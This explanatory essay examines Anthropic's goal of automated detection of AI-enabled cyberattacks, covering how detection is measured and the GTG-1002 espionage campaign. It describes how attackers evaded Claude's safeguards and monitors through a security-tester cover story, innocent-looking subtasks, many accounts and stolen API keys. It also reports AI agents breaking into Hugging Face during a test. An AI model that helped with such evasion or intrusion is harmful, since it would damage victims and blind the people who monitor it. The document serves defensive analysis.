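# Automated detection of large-scale AI-enabled cyberattacks: what it would take to catch a large majority with few people involved

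## The goal and the terms needed to read it

Automated detection of AI-enabled cyberattacks means using software to find people who are breaking into computer systems with the help of an AI model. An attack is AI-enabled if a deployed model does part of the work, such as writing malicious code, probing a victim's network or sorting stolen files. If the attacker uses the model through its provider, the company that runs it and serves it to users, every request passes through the provider's service, and the provider can search its records for signs of an attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this today with both software and human analysts. It is an open question how much of this work software could do alone and how many attacks it would then catch.

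Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of safety goals with target dates, includes "Fully automated attack investigations", due on January 1, 2027. Anthropic says it has already seen coordinated and sophisticated attempts to misuse its models for espionage, and that stopping them "requires more than blocking individual AI outputs", since it can take an investigation of patterns across many users and interactions. In one such campaign, the attackers split their work into small tasks that each looked innocent (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic says it believes it can build a system that "conducts effective investigations with minimal or no human involvement". Its first efforts will concern possible cyberattacks on "a subset of product surfaces". A product surface is a way of reaching a model, such as a chat site, a coding tool, a cloud company's platform or the provider's API, the interface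 through which other people's programs call the model.

In the four-sentence entry, Anthropic does not specify what makes an investigation effective, what share of attacks the system should find, or which surfaces belong to the subset. It is also unclear whether the January date applies only to the "initial efforts" or to something wider. The narrow reading seems more natural, and under it a system that investigates only cyberattacks, on one or two surfaces, could satisfy the goal.

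Detecting a large majority of sophisticated attacks with minimal human involvement is a stronger aim than the public summary states, and it is an interpretation of the goal. The summary sets no such threshold. However, Anthropic describes the planned system as "a major step forward for our ability to detect misuse at scale", which lends some support to this interpretation, because a system that missed most of the serious attacks would hardly fit that description.

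Anthropic may have a more exact test for the investigations goal than the one it publishes. *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of goals it has completed or changed, includes several entries with further paragraphs that give a test and a level of confidence. For a goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, the test was a report comparing the company's findings with those of outside participants in its bug bounty, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success. The public summary of the investigations goal gives no such test or level of confidence. Anthropic also redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid informing attackers about its defences. The complete version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that can request outside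 reviews of the company's risk reports. The concern about attackers has some force here, because an attacker who knew which surfaces the system did not cover would use those.

The goal was still open in the roadmap's October 19, 2026 version, which had not been updated again as of November 24. The May 5 version stated the goal in the same four sentences (Anthropic, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, those projects cover monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment and security.

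### What kind of promise it is

The roadmap is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as public goals that are "ambitious but achievable" and "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will publicly grade its own progress on them. It may change the goals, but it promises to try not to weaken one merely because the company cannot meet it.

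The one formal consequence of missing a goal is that Anthropic must discuss the miss in a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models that it must publish every three to six months. The report must also discuss changes to the roadmap. A miss on January 1, 2027 should therefore appear in the first report that covers events after that date. Outsiders don't have to check Anthropic's own judgment of whether it met a goal. The policy requires external review in two cases. One is when a report is heavily redacted and also covers a model past a very high capability threshold, the automation of AI research itself. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, which may be public or private. A third party also examines the company's compliance about once a year, but only with the main procedures.

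Anthropic has graded its goals candidly so far, but somewhat leniently. It had planned a small simulation of its work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In October 2026 it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but acknowledged in the same paragraph that it had not focused on the physical controls. It had earlier moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September because it wanted the staff for another security goal. It also retired a goal on keeping Claude in line with the company's published account of the model's intended character, while admitting that it had tested its own arguments less extensively than it had intended. Readers can follow this only because those goals had fairly detailed public texts. The detection goal is four sentences long and sets no threshold, so readers have much less to check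 a grade against.

Anthropic bases its case for goals of this kind on a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while its rivals continued, the least careful of them might take the lead, and the company that paused might lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still expects a published goal to be a "forcing function", meaning pressure that gets departments with competing priorities to cooperate.

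Reviewers disagree about how much this is worth. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI but in their own names. Their first reaction was rather negative, chiefly because Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. They became more positive on closer study. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, and that concrete near-term goals make its plans easier to judge. Their main reservation is that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". They suggest that the company could commit a minimum of staff or money to its roadmap goals. That would suit the investigations goal rather well, since an outsider could verify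 a staffing figure more easily than a claim to be effective.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concludes that everything in it depends on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He lists the investigations goal among the roadmap's dated aims and grants that the roadmap has some good details. But he objects that the policy's safety standards ask a company for a strong argument and then let the company judge its strength. He thinks people can always convince themselves when enough is at stake. The same objection applies to the investigations goal, whose only stated standard is effectiveness. If Anthropic published a measured result along with its verdict, it would answer much of the objection and give some support to Williams and Freund's more hopeful view.

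### The place of cyberattacks in the policy

Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, as Williams and Freund note, gave no explanation. They add that earlier versions had listed cyber only as a capability under "active assessment", never as a formal risk category, and suggest the company may have come to think such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic dropped the category because its models would now pass every test in it, and points out that OpenAI and Google both treat cyber as a core test. The table of risks in version 3.4 still has no row for cyber. Two of its four rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems and one covers automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's next assessment, thezvi (2026) wrote that he could see the argument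 that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still found the exclusion odd.

Anthropic takes a different position in its proposals to governments. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, lists offensive cyber operations among four main risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because the policy concerns only the most severe harms and the framework proposes laws. But the difference matters for the investigations goal. For chemical and biological weapons, the policy sets a standard for safeguards: a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It has no corresponding standard for cyberattacks that could define "effective" in the roadmap.

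The policy also lists what Anthropic will do by the time AI can automate research. That list includes red-teaming but not attack investigations. Only the roadmap connects attack investigations to that stage, as one of several goals, "most" of which Anthropic expects to have accomplished by then. The company considers it plausible that AI will reach that stage as early as the beginning of 2027.

### From a single exchange to a campaign

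Detection can succeed at one level of a provider's records and fail at another, so the levels need separate names. An exchange is one request and its answer. A session is a connected series of exchanges, such as an afternoon's work on one program. An account is the registered identity under which sessions run. A campaign is everything one actor does towards one set of aims, across any number of accounts, sessions or victims.

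Accounts differ from actors, because one person can register twenty accounts and a criminal group can share a single one. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) therefore labels actors rather than accounts, and calls them Generative Threat Groups (GTGs).

Suppose an attacker uses one account to ask about a known software flaw on the chat site, a second to have the API write a program that exploits it, and a third to sort a large directory of files in a coding tool. Each request could be part of a security professional's ordinary work. The evidence of a crime is in how the requests connect. The program exploits the flaw the first account asked about, and the files come from a machine the attacker broke into with that program. A system that judges each exchange separately can't detect these connections, however accurate its judgements are.

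Blocking, monitoring and investigating differ in how much evidence they can use. Blocking means refusing or cutting off an exchange while it is under way. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that scores an exchange for a defined kind of harm, and it must finish before the user has the whole answer. A monitor is any automated process that reads model use and flags some of it as suspect. It can work after the answer has gone out, so it can take longer and read more. An investigation gathers and weighs evidence across sessions and accounts to decide whether a campaign is under way and who is behind it.

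An early Anthropic plan shows how the stages can fit together. The company's policy history page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 description of the safeguards it then intended to build, mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A first classifier would update its score as the model produced its answer. A slower monitor would then use a small, cheap model to scan the content and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Next, the company would search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and make rapid repairs. It would send cases that called for judgement to human reviewers. The plan has no stage for reconstructing a campaign from many accounts. Meeting the 2027 goal would mean adding that stage for cyberattacks and automating most or all of it.

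People currently do part of this work. In an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says it identified them through automated safeguards combined with investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. Banning an account is different from investigating a campaign, though, because the attacker with three accounts can lose one and continue the campaign with the other two.

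Monitoring and investigating also depend on stored records, unlike blocking. Anthropic wrote in an archived goal on data retention that keeping no data for any customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse.

### Measuring a detector

Four quantities describe how well a detector works, and one example with invented counts can define them all. Suppose 100,000 accounts do security-related work on a model in a given month, attackers control 100 of them, and a monitor flags some accounts as suspicious.

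| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All accounts | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system detects, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags as attacks, 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are real attacks, 80 of 1,079, or about 7%.

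When few accounts belong to attackers, more than nine in ten of a monitor's alarms can be false, even if it catches four in five attackers and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless accounts. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to attackers. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belonged to attackers, the same monitor would raise 800 true alarms and 990 false ones, and its precision would rise to about 45%. A provider that reports only its precision or only its false positive rate therefore reveals little about how many attacks it catches.

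An investigator, human or automated, then has to sort the 1,079 marked accounts. If the investigator correctly clears 990 of the 999 harmless accounts and mistakenly clears 5 of the 80 attackers' accounts, 84 accounts remain, 75 of them attackers'. Precision rises to 89% and recall falls to 75%. Sorting the marked accounts cannot recover any of the 20 attackers' accounts that the monitor never marked. An investigator can find some of those only by working outwards from a marked account to others that share details with it, such as payment information or targets.

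Recall also depends on whether the provider counts accounts or campaigns. Suppose the 100 attacker accounts belong to ten campaigns, one with 70 accounts and nine small ones with 30 between them. The monitor's 80 hits might be all 70 accounts in the large campaign and ten from three of the small ones. It has then flagged at least one account in four of the ten campaigns, so its recall is 80% by account but 40% by campaign. If the 80 hits included at least one account from every campaign, recall by campaign would be 100%, although the table would be the same. A claim to catch a large majority of attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider says which unit it counted.

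These terms divide the goal into questions that can be answered separately. Which attacks are sophisticated enough to count, and how large must a campaign be? Has a provider detected a campaign when a monitor marks one of its accounts, or only when an investigation has established what the attacker is doing? Does a correct finding still count if it comes after the theft? Recall also depends on which uses of a model are included in the total, because some leave the provider little or nothing to read. For the uses it can read, the provider needs monitors that connect exchanges across sessions and accounts, and an automated investigator that can dismiss hundreds of false alarms without also dismissing the real attacks. In the invented table the number of missed accounts is known to be 20, but a real provider has to estimate that number before it can claim any majority. Finally, "minimal or no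 human involvement" could refer to the hours that people spend on each case, or to the decisions, such as banning a customer or warning a victim, that Anthropic would let software make alone.

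## What counts as a sophisticated or large-scale attack

In its roadmap entry, Anthropic uses the word "sophisticated" only for the espionage attempts it has already seen, not for the "potential cyber attacks" that the new system will investigate first. A system that investigated only crude attacks could therefore satisfy the published wording. The stronger aim, to catch a large majority of sophisticated attacks, depends on which attacks count as sophisticated. If a provider misses an attack and then classes it as unsophisticated, the attack no longer counts as a miss and the provider's recall goes up.

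Security writers distrusted the word "sophisticated" before attackers had language models. According to the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, the phrase "sophisticated cyber attack" spread over about a decade through news stories and press releases, which applied it to break-ins at banks, insurers, film studios and the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating "The Legend of Sophistication" in Cyber Operations* complains that "if everything is sophisticated, nothing is." It suggests that victims may use the word in the hope of a larger insurance payout, that security companies use it to compete for attention, and that journalists lack the forensic evidence to check. A provider reporting on its own detector is similarly tempted to call the attacks it caught sophisticated and the ones it missed ordinary. Publishing a definition before it starts counting would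 largely prevent this.

A definition of a sophisticated or large-scale attack could be based on the attacker's techniques or skill, the share of the work that is automated, or the harm done or intended. The same attack often ranks high on one of these measures and low on another.

### Techniques and skill

MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. Counting the techniques an attacker uses is the easiest way to measure sophistication, but it gives a routine phishing email the same weight as a break-in through a flaw that nobody else knows about.

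One alternative is to score each technique and rate the attack by its hardest one. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) defines a metric of this kind for attacks on space systems. Evidence about an attack is often incomplete, so investigators may have several possible reconstructions of it. If TEᵢ is the set of scores for the techniques in reconstruction i, then:

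highest possible sophistication = the maximum, over all i, of max(TEᵢ)

lowest possible sophistication = the minimum, over all i, of max(TEᵢ)

Suppose that in one reconstruction the attacker tricked an employee into giving up a password (score 0.3) and then copied files (0.4). In another, the attacker got in through an unknown flaw (0.9) and copied the same files. The attack's sophistication then lies between 0.4 and 0.9. A provider will often face a range like this because it sees only the steps for which the attacker used its model.

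*Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (2025) applied the metric to 108 attacks, using scores for 107 techniques. Every attack in the "seizure of control" category scored 0.9, while social engineering (tricking people) averaged 0.3. The researchers had to assign the technique scores themselves, and they acknowledge that the sophistication of social engineering varies greatly with how the attacker carries it out. Taking the maximum also ignores how an attack's steps fit together, so an amateur who copies one advanced exploit from the internet can score as high as a team that spends months inside a network.

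Skill seems closer to what most people mean by "sophisticated". *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication* (2026) defines sophistication in terms of specialised knowledge and effort, but acknowledges having no direct way to measure either. It instead measures the quality of the finished malware, using criteria inspired by an international standard for software quality, and calls this an incomplete substitute. AI makes the substitute worse, since good malware may now reflect the model's knowledge and effort. Unlike an analyst who has only the finished program, an AI provider can read the requests that produced it and judge how much the user understood.

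### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has compared several of these measures using real misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, a subset of those the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these accounts because they had enough detail about each one to map its activity to ATT&CK. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the tactics and techniques from each summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 distinct techniques.

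Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. The main example in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter write-up of the study, is writing malware, which 560 accounts (67.3%) did. About 65% used the model to disguise code or data, and about 55% used it to disable or get around security tools. Far fewer used it inside a victim's network; 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others.

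The researchers then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. It is the sum of three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, threat intelligence, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
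| Impact | 0–30 | Classifier scores, and investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

Claude grades technical sophistication from the account's prompts and tool use. It considers the expertise the work required, the operator's skill, whether the tools were custom-made and how deep the capability went.

Conventional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that the score is still meaningful when one component is missing or unclear. In one of their two examples, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding tool. In the other, a malicious actor builds working malware but there is no known victim yet. If that actor had 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, multiplication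 would give zero and addition would give 55. One drawback is that the score indicates how worrying a case is but does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Very different cases can also get the same total, so a clumsy attacker who did real damage could also score 55.

The usual signs of a dangerous attacker were weak predictors of this score. Technical sophistication had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for only about 7% or 8% of the variation. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The choice of interface made no clear difference, partly because 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

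The stage of the attack at which people used the model was more informative. Accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Several other techniques that attackers use inside a network, such as extracting stored passwords, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts. Part of this result may come from the scoring, because Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight. They removed technical sophistication from the score before testing its correlation, to avoid circularity, but they describe no similar correction for lateral movement.

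Rarity is a poor long-term guide, because rare techniques become common. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Over the same period, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase in risk, but they also think less skilled people were using models for live operations more often.

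Their main conclusion is that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous actors better than technique counts do. They base this on the case of GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The group received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer techniques than several low-risk accounts. It had built scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools and lets it link one step to the next. Using this scaffolding, Claude scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move through the victim's systems. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

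The study's 832 accounts give good support to the claim that the number of techniques is a weak indicator of risk. The evidence that orchestration indicates a serious attack comes mostly from one case, GTG-1002. ATT&CK has no identifiers for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the other 831 accounts as they counted lateral movement. GTG-1002 also scored 100, which requires full marks in every component, including skill and impact, so this case alone cannot show which of those qualities mattered most. Orchestration is probably an important sign of a serious attack, but nobody has yet measured how well it separates serious attacks from the rest.

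The study also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so 67.3% is the share of malware writers among those accounts. Lateral movement might be rare in the data because attackers prefer to do it themselves, because they switch to another model for it, or because Anthropic's monitors miss it. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they give no basis for estimating recall. The study treats each account as one actor, so a group that lost three accounts could appear three times.

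### Autonomy and harm

Operators like those of GTG-1002 had to build their own scaffolding, but much of it is now publicly available. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, public frameworks such as PentAGI, which link AI agents into an automated attack, reproduce much of the same scaffolding. The report describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which ran on these frameworks or on derivatives of them.

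A single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective broke into a software company and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 of its corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected.

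Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an operation. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, had already warned that it might not be enough to establish where an attack came from. According to Anthropic, the attacks were of familiar kinds, using stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, but they took less labour than before. The cases show that one person can run a campaign that would recently have needed a team, but not how common such attacks are, because the company chose them for being notable or new.

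If anyone can download the scaffolding, a provider can infer less about the attacker from autonomy than it could in 2025. Autonomy is still useful for describing the attack, since an autonomous attack can run faster and against more victims. But Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", because a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report. A definition based only on autonomy would exclude those break-ins. It might also include a Chinese group's thirteen AI agents, which collected documents on a schedule with no person involved. That was intelligence work but not a break-in, because the documents came from public websites.

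Harm is the measure victims care about, but it is the hardest to use in practice. A provider may never learn what an attacker did with a tool after copying it out of the chat, or may learn of the damage months later from the victim. The provider can assess intended harm earlier, but that requires judging what the user means to do.

The companies that build frontier models have not settled on one measure either. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, centres its taxonomy of cyber risks on two thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without a person. The Forum also notes that some companies separate deliberate misuse from unintentional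 hazards that arise from a model's abilities.

The individual companies' thresholds differed in January 2026. Anthropic referred to "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and gave three examples: finding new chains of zero-day exploits (which use flaws unknown to the software's maker), developing complex malware, and orchestrating extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. OpenAI's "high" threshold included automated operations against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's threshold concerned additional harm at a severe scale. Meta had one threshold for breaking into a well-protected corporate network and another for fraud at a scale that causes widespread economic damage.

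All these thresholds describe what a model can do, so a provider would have to adapt them to classify attacks. The Frontier Model Forum also observes that companies concentrate on less skilled attackers and generally say little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups could do the greatest harm. A detection target copied from the thresholds would have the same gap, even though the roadmap's own example is espionage.

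A workable definition could count an unauthorised campaign as sophisticated if the model autonomously carried out several linked stages of an attack on live systems, or if the harm done or clearly intended exceeded a level the provider had published in advance. The number of techniques used and signs of skill would still help monitors decide which accounts to examine, but a low score on either is a poor reason to leave an attack out of the total.

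### Scale and the unit of counting

An attack can be large without being sophisticated. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. It breaks down how hard each stage of an attack is into time, effort, knowledge and the difficulty of repeating it against more targets. AI can reduce any of these without reducing the others. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a fairly simple method on a huge scale, downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them for passwords that developers had left in the code. GTG-20006 used far more elaborate tools, and Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among its targets.

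Scale can mean the number of accounts, the number of victims or the volume of requests. In the earlier invented example, recall by account was twice recall by campaign, and the gap can be much wider. If one campaign uses 50 accounts and nine others use one each, a system that catches 45 of the 50 accounts and none of the nine has a recall of about 76% by account and 10% by campaign, counting the large campaign as caught.

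| What the provider counts | Caught | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 45 | 59 | 76% |
| Campaigns | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Campaigns with more than ten accounts | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Campaigns with a single account | 0 | 9 | 0% |

The detections are the same in every row. A provider that counted accounts could claim to have caught a large majority, and one that defined sophisticated attacks as those with many accounts could claim to have caught them all. Both claims would leave out nine campaigns that nobody noticed. Those campaigns could still be serious, since a single person can now attack dozens of organisations.

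Counting accounts is also misleading when attackers use stolen ones. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on other customers' API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. The attacker's software switched between keys and mixed its traffic with the owners'. An account in such a campaign belongs to a victim but also carries the attack, and the number of accounts reflects how many keys the attacker happened to find. Counting requests is no better, because one automated campaign would outweigh many slower ones run by hand. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

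The campaign is the best main unit for counting attacks, with accounts and known victims reported beside it. It is closest to what people mean by an attack, and an attacker cannot inflate the count by registering more accounts. Victims would be a good unit if providers could identify them all, but the records often show an address or a file name but no organisation.

The weakness of counting by campaign is that a campaign's boundaries depend on the provider's own investigation. If the provider in the example failed to link the 45 accounts, it might report stopping 45 attacks. A provider could also group too much together. Anthropic found several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that used different tools and ways of working, and concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation. If that makes them one campaign, catching a single affiliate could count as catching them all.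 It would be safer to count each separately run group as a campaign and record the links between groups.

### Hard cases

A definition of an attack needs the word "unauthorised", or it would include a penetration tester whom a company pays to break into its systems. The tester may use the same techniques as a criminal, with more skill and just as much automation. The proof of authorisation is usually a contract that the provider has never seen, which is one reason some providers verify security professionals in advance. The same person may also do both legitimate and criminal work. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted.

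Reconnaissance is harder to classify because a user who only maps a target's computers has not broken into anything, and students, researchers and system administrators do this too. Counting every such user would include many people who never intended an attack, but excluding them all would miss cases like GTG-10007, a Chinese espionage group whose members used AI to map the networks of foreign governments but concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims in China. The campaign is again the sensible unit, so reconnaissance should count when other evidence connects it to an attack or to a clear plan for one, and otherwise be treated as a lead to investigate.

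A novice with a ready-made framework ranks low on skill but may rank high on everything else. Requiring skill would exclude the group whose new abilities most worry the companies in the Frontier Model Forum. Under a definition based on autonomy or harm, the novice counts once the framework carries out several stages against someone else's live system. Running it on one's own test machine doesn't count, even though many of the requests to the model might look the same. The user in Guru and colleagues' example who accidentally writes a self-spreading exploit also falls outside the definition, but a provider would still want to know about that user, so a monitor can reasonably flag cases that the recall figure doesn't include.

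In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without a hostile user involved. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a test of their hacking ability.

AI agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, so a definition based on autonomy alone would include it. But a search for malicious customers would not have found it, because there was no customer whose intent could be judged. It belongs with the unintentional hazards that some companies separate from deliberate misuse. Anthropic's goal covers efforts to misuse its systems, starting with some of its product surfaces, so a similar incident in one of its own tests would probably fall outside the goal. A provider could fairly leave such incidents out of its recall for customer attacks if it reported them separately. Hugging Face still had to deal with a real intrusion, and any warning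 from the provider would have had to come from whoever was monitoring OpenAI's tests.

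## What counts as detecting an attack, and how soon

A provider that has decided which attacks to count still has to decide when it has detected one. People use the word "detect" for at least four events:

- Flagging: a monitor marks an exchange, a session or an account as suspect.
- Recognising: a person or an automated investigator concludes that the activity is an attack and not, for example, an authorised test.
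- Linking: the provider works out that separate accounts and sessions belong to one campaign.
- Stopping: someone acts early enough to prevent at least part of the harm, usually by cutting off the attacker or warning the victim.

These events often happen in this order, but not always. A classifier that blocks a request for malicious code may stop an attack that nobody recognises. A provider may ban an account for an obvious crime and learn a month later that it belonged to a campaign. A system can also flag attacks reliably but stop none of them, if its alarms are still in a queue while the attackers copy databases.

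Recall can therefore vary greatly depending on what counts as detection. Suppose that, out of ten campaigns, a provider's monitors flag some activity in nine. Its investigators recognise seven as attacks and link the accounts in five, and the provider cuts off two before any data leaves the victims' networks. The provider could accurately report that it detected 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the campaigns.

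### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002's espionage campaign shows how far apart these events can be. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025, about two months after the company noticed the activity. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and choosing which data to take.

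The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, told Congress in December 2025 that the group used many accounts, each running its own copy of the model on part of the work, and sent its traffic through a network that hid its origin (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The cover story mainly made the attack harder to recognise, while the use of many accounts made it harder to link the parts of the attack to each other.

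Anthropic flagged the campaign in mid-September. Graham testified that this was within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", though they may have started earlier. The alarm came from one of several automated systems that Anthropic used to look for suspicious use, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which are text and code patterns that security analysts use to spot malware. Anthropic attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack", so accumulated activity probably triggered the alarm, rather than a single request.

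Recognising the attack took longer. In the blog post accompanying the full report, Anthropic describes what it first detected only as suspicious activity, and says a later investigation found it to be espionage. People carried out that investigation, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. Anthropic doesn't give the date they became sure.

Linking took up much of the next ten days, as Anthropic mapped the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Accounts that investigators had not yet found could presumably keep working, and the first bans may have warned the operators that someone was looking.

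Anthropic only partly stopped the attack. The bans stopped the operators from using Claude, and the company notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But a handful of intrusions had already succeeded, and in one database theft Claude had created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning a Claude account does not close a back door in a victim's network, so those victims depended on the warning. Most of the thirty attempts failed, but Anthropic does not say how many it cut short and how many failed because of the targets' defences or Claude's mistakes. It also gives no dates for the successful intrusions, which could have happened before the alarm or during the ten days after it.

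At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham cited the hidden network, the small tasks and the cover story. Magaziner thought a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly. Such a rule might well have flagged GTG-1002 on its first day. It would also have flagged the real security testers the group was imitating, and an investigator would still have had to tell the attackers from the testers.

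Anthropic's blog post originally claimed that the attack made "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, repeated the first figure in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary he wrote within a day of the post's publication, and wondered how so busy an operation had initially avoided detection. Thousands of requests per second would stand out among almost any provider's customers. The corrected figure makes the initial lack of detection less puzzling, because several requests per second, divided among many accounts, might look like ordinary coding agents.

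### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers first complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that let defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

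Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later testified that these partners included other AI labs. Private sharing would help the partners find the attackers, but it doesn't let the public check anything. Anthropic has since become more open. Its September 2026 threat report includes indicators for several other groups, such as the network addresses they attacked from.

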